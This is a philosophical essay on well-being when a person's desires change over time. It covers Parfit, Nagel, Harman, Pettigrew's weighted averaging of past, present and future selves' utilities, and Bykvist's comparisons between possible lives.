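According to value-fulfilment theories, such as those of the philosophers Jason Raibley and Valerie Tiberius, well-being depends mainly on whether people realise their values. Mariqueo-Russell explains that Raibley defines valuing something as having a favourable attitude towards it that one stably identifies with. People normally approve of having this attitude, take it to represent who they want to be, and see it as justifying what they do. The more intense the attitude is and the more closely a person identifies with it, the more they benefit from realising the value. For Raibley, well-being also depends on the person's disposition to realise their values and on some of their feelings.

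These conditions exclude a driver's passing urge to shout at another motorist, and probably the addict's craving. The person already has these values, unlike the preferences of a fully informed adviser. The theory therefore provides some stability without replacing the person's own point of view.

Mariqueo-Russell doubts that we need it to deal with addiction. Most people in the addict's position would want to be free of the craving, and frustrating this second-order desire could make the addiction bad for them overall. Someone without that desire may identify with the craving to some degree, and then a value-fulfilment theory might have to count it too. But this defence of desire theory works only if the wish to be free is strong enough. In the sum above, that wish counts for 2 a day and the craving for 10, so the theory still implies that the addict is better off overall.

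A more serious problem is that babies, many animals and some adults can't have values in this sense, although their lives can clearly go well or badly. If something else determines their well-being, the standard for a child's life changes when the child becomes able to value things, and may change back if the person later loses this ability. Mariqueo-Russell notes that a person's well-being could then rise or fall dramatically just because they had gained or lost the ability.

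People's values can also change. Requiring stable identification rules out moods, but the woman who lost her faith stably identified with religious values for forty years and may do the same with secular ones for the rest of her life. We still need to decide which set of values to use when we judge her life as a whole.

### Goods that don't depend on desire

Objective list theories offer the most stable standard, because they hold that some things are good or bad for people whatever they want. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, having children and being a good parent, developing one's abilities, and being aware of true beauty. The bad things might include being deceived and losing one's liberty or dignity. Objective list theorists think people don't want to be deceived because it is bad for them, whereas desire theorists think it is bad for them because they don't want it.

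The list of goods stays the same however often a person's preferences change. If the adventurer had more knowledge and love in his youth than in his old age, and the two periods were otherwise equal, his youth was better, whatever he thinks at seventy. The theory also explains why some people seem to want the wrong things even when they have all the facts. Parfit discusses John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns, and supposes that he could do important work in mathematics instead. If only the man's informed preferences matter, counting grass could be better for him.

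But an objective list can count things as good for a person who doesn't care about them. Parfit asks whether knowledge or the awareness of beauty would be good for someone who neither enjoyed it nor wanted it to continue. Many people would say no, which is the intuition behind the resonance constraint. He suggests a composite view that might satisfy both sides, on which a person benefits from having knowledge, loving and being loved, or being aware of beauty, while strongly wanting these things. On this view, the grass-counter gains little because counting grass isn't worthwhile, and a bored scholar gains little because he or she doesn't care about knowledge.

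Bykvist also thinks a hybrid of this kind has many merits. It improves the fit with the person, but it does so by making well-being depend on desire again. If a scientist loses all interest in science at sixty, she still has her knowledge. We then have to decide whether that knowledge still benefits her because she wanted it for forty years, or whether she has to want it now.

*The Desire Machine* proposes a more flexible combination. It begins with a machine that alters your brain so that you want everything that happens. You would have no frustrated desires, but you would be pleased about every injustice and have no motivation to change anything. To avoid the conclusion that you should enter, we can weight each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, meaning how much its object is worth desiring. Suppose you would have a hundred satisfied desires of strength 5 in the machine, each with a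 fittingness of 0.1, and twenty of the same strength outside it, each with a fittingness of 0.8. Your weighted total would be 50 in the machine and 80 outside it.

Whether a desire is fitting can depend on who has it. A desire for dog food is fitting for a dog but not for its owner. If fittingness can also depend on a person's age, that would help explain why it is appropriate for children to lose some of their desires as they grow up. But then a desire for adventure may be fitting at twenty and a desire for quiet at seventy. If the two are equally fitting, weighting desires by how fitting they are gives us no reason to prefer the young man's view of his life to the old man's.

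## Present desires against foreseen later ones

Nagel's adventurer asks at twenty why he should save for an old age he doesn't yet care about. He is asking what he has reason to choose, which is a different question from what is good for him. Some philosophers think he should act on the desires he has when he chooses. Others think the desires he expects to have later already give him reasons.

### The present-aim theory

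In the simplest version of what Parfit calls the present-aim theory, each of us has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the desires we have now, including those about the distant future. This is almost the reverse of Hare's rule. If the adventurer now wants to be on expeditions in his seventies, and no other present desire counts against it, the present-aim theory implies that he should sign the contract that will keep him there, even though he knows he will hate it.

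Parfit describes two more demanding versions of the present-aim theory. The deliberative version is based on what a person would want now if they knew the facts and thought clearly. On the critical version, which he defends, even well-informed desires can be irrational. He imagines a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man has no false beliefs, but he would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. A critical theorist can call this preference irrational. The critical version can also require people to care equally about every part of their lives, as long as it doesn't require this to be their strongest concern. A present-aim theorist therefore doesn't have to approve of someone who neglects their old age.

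The present-aim theory differs from advice to enjoy the moment because a person's present desires can be about the future. Parfit describes a person in agony that will end for good in one minute. Pressing a button would stop the agony at once, but it would return within a few minutes and continue for fifty years. If people ought to care only about their present state of mind, this person should press the button. On the present-aim theory, they should probably not press it, since most people in that position would want, even during the agony, to avoid the fifty years.

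The present-aim theory also differs from the self-interest theory. Parfit imagines choosing a painful death to save several other people, when he could have let them die and lived well without remorse. In this case he knows the facts, and saving them is what he most wants. A self-interest theorist has to call his choice irrational, but a present-aim theorist can call it rational.

### Self-interest attacked from two sides

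Parfit thinks the self-interest theory is unstable because it lies between the present-aim theory and impartial morality. A moralist asks why I should put my own happiness before someone else's greater happiness. The self-interest theorist answers that a reason can be a reason for me without being one for everybody. But a present-aim theorist can ask why a reason can't be a reason for me now without being one for me at other times. Anyone deciding what to do asks "What shall I do now?", and Parfit sees no good ground for holding that "I" can make a difference to reasons but "now" can't.

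He admits that the analogy is formal and that times don't resemble people. A self-interest theorist can therefore reply that the boundary between lives matters in a way that the boundary between years does not. If I save at twenty, I spend the money myself at seventy, but nobody repays me for what I give up for a stranger. Sidgwick, too, thought the distinction between individuals "real and fundamental".

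This reply works less well when a person's values will change. Parfit quotes Nagel's description of a young man who values spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and who believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. On the self-interest theory, before signing a petition he must weigh the chance that it will embarrass his more conservative middle-aged self, and he may discount this only for the chance that he won't change. Parfit thinks nobody can rationally give equal weight to ideals they consider justified and ideals they consider worthless. If the young man expected to grow wiser and knew what he would then believe, he would in effect believe it already. If he still wonders whether it is arrogant to trust his present judgement, that doubt would oblige him to consider the values of everyone as likely to be right as he is, not just those of his later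 self.

### Nagel's argument about future reasons

In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Nagel defended the opposing view that reasons are timeless, so there is already reason to promote whatever there will be reason to promote. He used this account of prudence to prepare for an account of altruism. One of his examples, which *Nagel's Internalism* discusses, is a future stay in Italy. If the stay will give you a reason to speak Italian, you already have a reason to enrol in a beginners' class, even if you have no present desire to speak the language.

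Nagel also argued that absurdities follow if only present desires give reasons. MacIntosh (2001) lists them in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*. On that view, I may have no reason to prepare for something I know I will want to do, and I may have reason to prepare for something I know I will have reason not to do when the time comes. I may also have reason to do today what I will have reason to undo tomorrow. Nagel thought that anyone who accepts this treats their future self as less real than their present one.

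Nagel's claim is about foreseen reasons, so a foreseen desire matters now only if it will give a reason later. He allows that the young man might be so convinced that his later values are worthless that he refuses to let them count. A self-interest theorist also can't simply borrow the argument. Nagel held that recognising oneself as one person among others makes reasons impersonal, just as recognising the present as one time among others makes them timeless. Parfit points out that if Nagel is right about both, I have as much reason to promote your interests as my own, which self-interest theories deny. Nagel later gave up the claim about persons, which leaves his claim about times open to Parfit's question about "I" and "now".

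Philosophers who agree that all reasons come from desires have the same dispute. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring*, describes a young hiker who walks along cliff edges without a rope and says he doesn't care at all if he ends up in a wheelchair. David Sobel thinks the hiker does have a reason to be careful, because if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to make getting it easier. Sobel defends this principle by saying that people who follow it serve their own concerns. Shemmer objects that this assumes what Sobel needs to prove, that later concerns already count. The fact that those concerns will be mine doesn't show that they count now, since my birthday in ten years will also be mine and I have no reason to celebrate it today.

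Shemmer adds the case of a man who will lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to making money. It seems wrong that he must start working towards that life now, when it doesn't attract him. The case is a good objection to a principle that covers every future reason, but it doesn't show that future agony gives no reason. Shemmer thinks future reasons sometimes count. People often misjudge what they care about, so they can have reason to adopt stable policies towards the future instead of trusting how they feel on the day. The hiker may be wrong that he doesn't care about the wheelchair, but if he is right, on this view he has much less reason to use a rope.

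### Respecting each time's reasons

MacIntosh replies to Nagel that a theory based on present desires already respects a person's reasons at every time. On this view, a desire can justify an action only while the person has it. The young man should therefore act on his present desires until others replace them, and then act on those. The two sets never give him reasons at the same time, so he never faces contradictory demands. MacIntosh thinks that requiring him to act on later desires before he has them would disrespect his present reasons.

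Foreseen desires can still affect what he should do. He may already want his later cravings satisfied, or want his life to go well for his future self. Satisfying a later desire may also be a means to something he wants now. Someone who wants to write tomorrow has reason to buy food today, because they will be hungry before they start. A later desire can instead be an obstacle to what someone wants now. MacIntosh imagines someone who most wants a career that needs total commitment, would settle for a less demanding one, and likes temporary jobs least. They foresee a strong desire for children that would probably ruin the demanding career and leave them with temporary work in mid-life. Even if they don't now care about satisfying that desire, they should train for the less demanding career, because otherwise they will probably end up with the work they like least.

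These considerations make most ordinary prudence reasonable and weaken Nagel's charge of absurdity. But they don't help someone whose present desires give them no reason to prepare. If the adventurer spends everything at twenty, his seventy-year-old self will be free to act on his own desires but will have few resources for doing so.

### When every lost desire looks like a mistake

The present-aim theory's implications are hardest to accept when a person might lose a desire. *The Desire Machine* explains that wanting something tends to make us bring it about, so if we stop wanting it, it becomes less likely to happen. The loss is therefore bad, judged by what we want beforehand. Suppose a girl of seven wants to be an astronaut with strength 10. Her chance of becoming one is 1 in 10 if she goes on wanting it and 1 in 1,000 if she doesn't. By her present desire, keeping the ambition has an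 expected value of 1 and losing it a value of 0.01. This desire would count strongly in favour of taking a pill that fixed the ambition for life. By the same reasoning, almost none of us should have given up our childhood desires.

The argument doesn't apply to conditional desires, which a person wants fulfilled only if she still has them. The girl may also have other desires that count against the pill, such as a wish to choose her own career as an adult. But if her ambition is unconditional and strong enough, the simplest version of the theory implies that outgrowing it would be a mistake. The deliberative version avoids this implication only if better information would have removed the desire, but Parfit lost his wish to be a poet without discovering any error.

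MacIntosh accepts much of this. If having a value affects only one's own actions, he thinks one should keep it, because one will then do more to promote its object. He makes two exceptions. The first is a value that hinders its own aim, as when a man's wish to be attractive to women makes him unattractive. The second is a value that nothing can now promote, so someone who loved collecting peaches may take up philosophy once peaches are extinct. Changes that come with growing up fit neither exception, and MacIntosh calls them non-rational. Calling them that avoids blaming the adult, but it doesn't explain why outgrowing a childhood ambition seems appropriate. He also leaves open whether it is rational to act on desires acquired in this way.

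We could instead judge a change by the desires that follow it. *The Desire Machine* compares acquiring a desire to go to Mars with acquiring a desire to take up woodworking. After either change, you would favour the desire you had acquired, but the desire for woodworking is easier to satisfy, so it seems the better one to acquire. By the standard of ease, the best change would come from the machine that makes you want everything that happens.

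### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide what to do by considering how they will later feel about it, without relying on any theory. Harman (2009) opens *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* with the example of an evening when she could work on a paper or go to a film. She knows that if she works, she will be glad of it tomorrow, and she concludes that she should work.

1. I predict that I will be glad I made this choice, and that my preference for having made it will be reasonable and not based on misleading evidence.
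2. If I reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when I will be no worse informed and no worse a judge of value, I should have that preference now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

The principle in the second step resembles one about belief. If I know I will reasonably believe something tomorrow, when my evidence will be at least as good, it seems I should believe it today. Harman replies that beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, whereas what it is reasonable to prefer can change because the people we love change.

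Harman gives the example of a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and reasonably be glad that she had it, even if she recognises that her life would have gone better had she waited. But at fourteen she has no child to love, so she can't use that love to justify conceiving one. If she waits, she may have a different child in her twenties, and she will be glad of that too. Harman denies that being glad either way makes both choices reasonable, because waiting would be so much better for the girl.

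How glad a person would later be about a choice doesn't determine whether she should make it, either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can only just manage. A fifth would leave all of them considerably worse off. If Mary has the child, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad that she was prudent. Her preference would be stronger if she had the child because she would love it, but that doesn't make having it a good idea.

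A more disputed example concerns parents deciding whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that would let the child hear. If they refuse, the child will probably become a happy deaf adult whose deafness has shaped their character, and the parents and child will then be glad of the refusal. Harman thinks they will be reasonable to be glad, but that the parents should still choose the implant because deafness closes off more than it offers. She acknowledges that this judgement is controversial, but her objection to inferring from their later gladness that they should refuse now doesn't depend on it. She objects because the parents will love the adult their child becomes, but that person's character doesn't exist yet when they have to decide.

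Later preferences can mislead us even when no attachment is involved. Harman borrows a case from Parfit in which you could have a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday you should choose Sunday. But if you woke on Sunday and couldn't remember whether you'd had the operation on Saturday, you would hope you had, because the pain would be over. If the second step were correct, foreseeing that hope would give you a reason on Thursday to prefer the more painful operation.

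Harman still thinks the reasoning about her paper is good. Working is the better choice, and this is why she will be glad of it, so her gladness is evidence that she should work. Her gladness is not evidence if she knows that it will be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from love for someone. Nor is it evidence if it will come from an inability to identify with the person she would otherwise have been. This last condition is relevant to the adventurer. Harman imagines joining the army reserves in peacetime and coming to value the toughness and respect for authority that army life would give her. She would be glad she had joined, but her gladness is not evidence that she should join.

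Desire theorists can't adopt Harman's diagnosis unchanged. As she notes, they think the satisfaction of later desires helps to make a choice right, whereas she treats later gladness only as a sign that the choice was right. Her cases still show that foreseen desires have the strongest claim to count now when the person will have them whatever they choose. Someone who is certainly going to Italy will need Italian whatever they do today, but the fourteen-year-old will have a child to love only if she conceives, so she can't treat that love as a need she will have anyway.

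### Room for the later self

A person can recognize a later self's claim without adopting its desires in advance. In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* (2023), Viganò argues that we must preserve the later self's ability to act on its own principles, whatever they turn out to be. She calls this the later self's right to an open present, adapting the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future. Feinberg thought parents should not close off important options before a child is old enough to choose.

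This right protects what people need for almost any way of life, such as health, an adequate education, an income and basic freedoms, but it doesn't require us to keep every option open. A young athlete may train for a professional career but should also get an education that would allow a different one, because her later self may abandon sport and has no obligation to follow the earlier plan. By this standard, the adventurer can spend his twenties on expeditions and sign whatever petitions he likes, but he should not wreck his health or accept a contract that he couldn't get out of at seventy.

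Feinberg would not extend the right to adults, because he thought an adult's present autonomy "takes precedence even over his probable future good". Viganò answers that a later self, like a child, cannot defend its interests against the person deciding. She answers the objection that a later self doesn't exist yet by arguing that injecting someone with a virus that will kill them in fifteen years still violates their right to life. That is true, but in her example one person harms another, and Feinberg was talking about what adults may do to themselves.

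Another objection is that nobody can owe themselves a duty, because they could release themselves from it whenever they liked. Viganò replies that only the later self could give the release, and the later self can't yet be asked. Her reply treats one person at two times as two agents, which she does for practical purposes only. Those who reject this treatment can still accept that letting a person act at each time on the desires he has then is fair to him at seventy only if his choices at twenty have left him something to decide. MacIntosh's position seems to need this more modest point.

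## Weighing past, present and future selves together

If a person's later desires, and perhaps past ones, have some claim on a present choice, we need a way to weigh them against what the person wants now. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes combining all these desires the way a group combines its members' views. He had spent more than ten years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he thought becoming a parent might change what he valued.

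He works with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much a person values it, and a credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. To evaluate an option, the person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by their credence that the option will lead to it, and adds up the results. They should choose an option with the highest total. This calculation needs a single set of utilities, but a person whose values change has different sets at different times.

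### Three solutions Pettigrew rejects

One response to the problem of changing preferences is to deny that utilities ever really change. Suppose a friend offers on Monday to bring you ice cream on Friday. You enjoy lemon sorbet more at the start of the week and dark chocolate more at the end, so you should ask for chocolate. You value the same pleasure all week, and only what gives you that pleasure changes. Pettigrew accepts this for tastes. If a man's pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety, he should not pay for it just because he would enjoy it today.

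To cover every change of values, we would have to say that people always value getting whatever they endorse at the time. This comes close to Hare's rule, and Pettigrew has two objections to it. The first concerns Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but sees no value in a half-written one. She expects to stop caring as soon as she finishes. On no day will she get what she wants on that day, yet it seems rational for her to start writing. (A concurrentist about well-being could agree, and say that the finished novel will nevertheless do her no good.)

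The second objection is that the unchanging-utility view makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, so conservation suits her better. But police work would probably make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. The view therefore requires her to join the police, however much her values would change. Pettigrew thinks this gives too little weight to what she cares about now.

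Another solution relies on higher-order utilities, which measure how much people value having particular values. Giang values only seriousness, but he would like to care a little more about frivolity, as his friend Gail does, so it seems sensible for him to spend more time with her. However, people's values and their higher-order utilities can change together. Someone who doesn't want children and is content not to want them may become a parent and then be equally content to want them. Pettigrew also sees no reason why higher-order utilities should always take priority. A person who enjoys reality television but wishes they preferred Handel could resolve the conflict by giving up the wish.

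Strohmaier (2021), reviewing Pettigrew's book for *The Philosophical Quarterly*, suggests that higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages they get, especially as they return later. The complaint is reasonable, because Giang's wish to be less serious seems relevant to how much weight he should give the preferences of the less serious person he may become, even if it doesn't settle what he should do.

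The last solution treats a person's values as estimates of what is objectively valuable. On this view, a woman who gives up music for physics has changed her beliefs about which is better, and we can handle that change like any other change of belief. We often defer to what we expect to believe later, but not always. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms and expects to believe in ten minutes that they are floating in outer space shouldn't start believing it now.

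Pettigrew agrees that there are some objective facts about value, for example that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But he objects that this solution needs far too many of them. It would require a fact about whether physics is better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much.

### One person as a group

Pettigrew's own proposal is that the present self makes decisions on behalf of a group consisting of all the person's selves. It should use its own current credences, because every self is trying to believe what is true, and the present self can treat the opinions of the others as evidence. Values are different. If I decide for a group using my own best estimate of the facts, nobody can accuse me of unfairness, but they can if I consult only my own values. The present self should therefore average the utilities of all the selves:

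V(a) = Σₛ P(s given a) × [w₁U₁(a, s) + w₂U₂(a, s) + … + wₙUₙ(a, s)]

Here *a* is an option, and *s* is one way things might turn out, including how the person's values develop. P is the person's present credence that *s* will come about if they choose *a*. U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities that the selves at different times give to *s*, and w₁ to wₙ are the selves' weights, which add up to 1. The person should choose an option with the highest V.

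Suppose a man is choosing between a job with constant travel and a settled one near home. He knows what each job involves, and his values will develop the same way whichever he takes.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Weights 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | Weights 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| B: settled | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Moving a tenth of the weight from the present self to the future self reverses the result. The past and future selves each prefer job B by 4 points, while the present self prefers job A by 3, so A wins only if the present self has more than four-sevenths of the weight. Two people who agree on the formula and all six utilities could still disagree about which job he should take, because they could weight the selves differently.

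The same is true of Aneri. Pettigrew supposes that she now rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5. As a police officer she would rate police work at 10, while as a conservation officer she would still rate conservation at 5. If she ignores her past selves, she should join the police if her present self has less than five-sevenths of the weight, and choose conservation if it has more.

Pettigrew defends averaging by arguing that a compromise should be no further from the members' views than necessary. Suppose three friends rate going to the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and playing darts at 6, 9 and 3. A compromise of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts is poor because 6 and 4 would be closer to all three friends' ratings. On the measure of distance he defends, weighted averages are exactly the compromises that avoid this fault. But they include averages that give one friend all the weight, so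 the argument doesn't help to choose the weights.

One could instead ask what the selves would agree to in a contract with each other. If each wanted above all to avoid doing very badly, they would choose the settled job, because none of them rates it below 5, while the past self rates travel at 2. This method removes the need to weight the selves, but only by assuming that they are very cautious. It would also let a minor interest of one self block something that mattered greatly to the others.

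Averaging has an odd consequence when people want the same thing for opposite reasons. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Maura would rate a film about the president at 3 and a political drama set in the city at −5. She is 75% confident that it is about the president, so her expected utility is 1. Noni's ratings and credences are the reverse, so her expected utility is also 1. Both would rather go than stay at home, which they rate at 0. But whichever film it is, the average of their ratings is −1, so if they decide by that average, they should stay at home.

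The result therefore depends on whether we average their ratings of "seeing *Washington*" or of the two possible films. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves will ever care about, and averaging the ratings of those detailed outcomes. This gives a definite result, but it is hard to do for a person who doesn't yet know what they will come to care about.

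### Comparing utilities between selves

The job example assumes that the future self's 7 represents more utility than the present self's 5. If the future self's utilities should all be a fifth higher, the correct ratings are 3.6 for travel and 8.4 for the settled job. With the original weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the averages become 6.08 for travel and 6.12 for the settled job, so the settled job wins. An error in comparing the selves' utilities can therefore change the result, just as a change in the weights can.

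The usual way of measuring utility doesn't let us compare utilities between a person's past, present and future selves. We assign, say, 0 to a person's worst outcome and 100 to their best. If they think a guaranteed holiday is exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, its utility is 70. But the choice of 0 and 100 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the method can't show whether 70 for one self is more or less than 70 for another.

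Harsanyi's solution is to imagine being each person in turn and ask which position one would prefer. Pettigrew doubts this works in the cases that matter most. A childless person may be unable to judge whether losing their job now would be worse than being a parent whose child loses a job.

He also rejects the rule that everyone's worst outcome counts as 0 and everyone's best as 1. A man who keeps imagining more horrible tortures would keep lowering the bottom of his scale. Everything above it, including a lemon ice cream, would then get a higher number, although he wouldn't want the ice cream any more than before.

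A more promising idea is to look for things the person values equally before and after the change. Joining the police probably won't affect how much Aneri likes chocolate ice cream. However, the calculation uses the utilities of complete outcomes, which include her job, and she values that differently after joining. Only the difference in utility between having chocolate and having vanilla stays the same. This fixes the size of a unit on her later scale, but not where zero is. The position of zero matters because her two options lead to different future selves, and raising all the utilities of only one of them could change the result.

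Pettigrew's solution is to compare changes in how much a person values an outcome with differences in how much she used to value two outcomes. Suppose Aneri used to rate one outcome at 3 and another at 5. As a police officer, she judges that the first has risen in her estimation by as much as the gap she used to see between them, so its utility on the old scale is now 5. A second judgement of this kind gives another fixed point, and two points determine the whole scale.

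This is a sensible method for someone looking back, as long as they remember how strongly they used to want things. But Aneri has to choose beforehand, so she needs to predict what her later self would want. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we can't do this for experiences that are completely new. Pettigrew replies that we can treat our later utilities like any other unknown fact and assign credences to the possibilities. Sarah Moss objects that credences based on a few statistics about other people aren't knowledge. Pettigrew answers that a decision requires justified credences, which can fall short of knowledge. If he is right, Aneri can apply the formula without knowing what she will be like, but the closer the averages are, the less she should rely on the result.

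### How much weight each self should have

Pettigrew thinks that rationality places few limits on how we weigh our past, present and future selves, and that the limits he does find are closer to moral requirements. He offers considerations for people to reflect on instead of a rule. Most of them develop Parfit's idea that we have reason to care more about selves with whom we have strong psychological connections, such as shared memories, beliefs and values. On this view, a twenty-year-old may give more weight to himself at thirty than at seventy.

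The present self can also give itself extra weight. If it had to count every self equally, a person could end up acting on values that were hardly their own, and Pettigrew thinks rationality doesn't require this alienation. But he doesn't call equal weights irrational. In a short 2021 article, he adds that the present self must give future selves some weight because its decisions affect them, and that this still leaves "a lot of wiggle room".

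Past selves are harder to include, and Brandt thought it strange to decide based on what one wanted ten years ago. A common counterexample to giving past desires weight is a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew doesn't rely on it because he suspects that the man still has his old values and is merely tempted to act against them. He is more willing to accept the request of a woman who sincerely converts while in good health, is then fatally injured, and asks for a priest.

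Pettigrew's own argument begins with Roshni, a young woman undecided about university. Her late grandmother gave up many of her own interests to educate Roshni and wanted her to go. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let this settle her decision. Pettigrew compares her with Blandine, who spent years practising music and studying at school, but has recently lost interest in music and decided on physics. Blandine's past selves gave up time with friends, and without that work she wouldn't have a university place. He concludes that a person who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves must give some weight to what those selves wanted, and more weight for greater sacrifices.

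The grandmother died still wanting Roshni to study, whereas Blandine changed her mind. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's earlier selves never changed theirs, but went out of existence with their values intact, as the grandmother did. This reply assumes that a person really is a group of selves. Anyone who thinks that Blandine is one person who has withdrawn her old ambition, as Asker's account suggests, will not think she owes anything to anybody else.

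Pettigrew's view also faces a difficulty about what counts as a sacrifice. He denies that a favour done to put someone in your debt creates any obligation, because a favour done in the hope of a return is an investment rather than a sacrifice. But Blandine's younger selves presumably practised in the hope that she would become a musician. By the same test, much of their effort was also an investment, so the obligation to them would be smaller than Pettigrew suggests.

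Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, praises the book but thinks leaving the weights open limits its practical use. She discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can bind himself to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should bind himself. Burri points out that the formula can't explain why, since some weights favour the charity and others the portraits.

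The appeal to psychological connection favours Fernando's present values. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer the charity later. The same reasoning implies that she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later self because its values are morally better, and nothing in Pettigrew's theory prevents this. In a choice like the one between the two jobs, the formula is certain to exclude an option only if every self prefers the other. Burri still recommends the book to people who want guidance, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

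### Bricker's fixed weights

Bricker had proposed a similar average in 1980, but without adjustable weights. He scores each life a person could lead by averaging the utility they would give to that whole life at each moment of living it. The most prudent life is the one with the highest average. If the three selves in the job example represent equally long periods, travel scores about 4.3 and the settled job 6, so the settled job is the prudent choice, even though the man now prefers to travel.

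Bricker uses an average because a total would favour longer lives just for containing more ratings. Suppose a man with incurable cancer can die now, at fifty, or live through a final year of deterioration. Throughout his life he rates the shorter life at 101 and the longer one at 100. If we count one rating for each year, the longer life has the higher total, 5,100 against 5,050, although he has always preferred the shorter one. The average correctly ranks the shorter life higher.

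Each life is also judged by the person who would lead it. Bricker's would-be philosopher should therefore move to Wyoming, where he would be more satisfied than as a taxi driver. The same reasoning seems to imply that he should take a pill that would make him satisfied with anything. Bricker replies that such a sharp break in a person's preferences would be like death, so the satisfied person might be someone else. He adds that survival may be a matter of degree, and a full theory would then have to take those degrees into account. That would bring Bricker's view closer to that of Pettigrew, who already lets the weight of each self depend on psychological connection.

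### A person's good or a rational choice?

Pettigrew's average is a guide to choosing, but it would make a poor account of a person's good. Suppose the man with the two jobs always gives 0.6 to whichever self is present. At first the weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and he prefers travel. Years later his future self is the present one, and the weights become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Travel now scores 4.4 and the settled job 6.3. If these averages measured his good, travel would have been the better life for him when he chose it and the worse one later, although no self had changed its opinion of either job. This kind of instability led Bykvist to look for a standard that doesn't depend on when we ask.

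The shift is less troubling for a theory of choice, because different selves are deciding. But someone could exploit him by selling him the travelling job now and charging him to exchange it later. Pettigrew discusses this problem in connection with the philosopher Arif Ahmed's objection to Parfit's defence of discounting the future, and argues that being exploitable doesn't make a person irrational.

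Debts to past selves also fit better in a theory of choice than in a theory of well-being. Blandine may have a reason to join a band out of gratitude to her younger selves, but gratitude can require her to do something that isn't good for her.

Bricker's average is a better candidate for a theory of a person's good because it gives the same result at every time. It is only an account of prudence, so one could accept what it implies about the two jobs and still think it rational for the man to travel. But fixed weights also commit Bricker to counting abandoned desires in full for as long as the person had them, unless they were conditional on their own persistence. Someone who thinks a change of mind cancels a desire will therefore reject his average.

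## Choices that change the desires they will be judged by

In many important choices, what a person will later want depends on what they choose now. The man choosing between two jobs was in a different position, because he knew that his values would develop in the same way whichever he took. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes a philosopher who could teach in Oxford or move to Sweden and play the folk fiddle for a living, and who will prefer whichever life he leads to the other.

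Bykvist's second case is the reverse. A man is deciding whether to marry. If he marries, he will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, decide that his own falls short, and wish he were single. If he stays single, he will have lower standards and wish he were married.

One of Bykvist's grids fits this story. It works like the attitude matrix, except that its rows and columns stand for the two lives the person in the story could lead, rather than for two times.

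| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Self who marries | −2 | 0 |
| Self who stays single | +8 | +6 |

If he marries, he will mildly dislike his life and be neutral about the single life he gave up. If he stays single, he will like his life but think he would have liked marriage more. To avoid other difficulties, Bykvist assumes that both lives are equally long and that each self's attitudes never change and are directed at a life as a whole.

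### Two principles that conflict

Desire theorists tend to accept two principles about such cases. The first is that a life is good for you if and only if you would favour it while leading it. The second is that one life is better for you than another if you would prefer it whichever of the two you led. Bykvist shows that these principles contradict each other. Suppose the man who marries would be neutral about his marriage and mildly dislike the thought of being single.

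| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Self who marries | 0 | −2 |
| Self who stays single | +8 | +6 |

Both selves now prefer marriage, so by the second principle marriage is better for him. But by the first principle the single life is good for him, because he would like it, and the married life isn't, because he would be neutral about it. A life that isn't good for someone can't be better for them than one that is. The argument relies only on which lives each self likes and how he ranks them, so we don't need to compare the strength of the two selves' attitudes.

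Bykvist gives up the second principle. He compares how much the man would favour each life while leading it, a solution he had proposed in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). This means comparing the entries on the grid's diagonal, as he does for periods within one life. The single life scores higher, by 6 to −2 in the first grid and by 6 to 0 in the second. Neither self judges the other's life, and the result is the same whatever the man decides.

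McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, agrees that prudence tells us to create whichever future self will be better off. But he suspects that Bykvist gives no weight to a person's preference for another life over the one they have. McKerlie also describes someone who is satisfied with their career but deeply regrets never writing a book that expressed their best ideas, and this regret seems to make the person's life worse.

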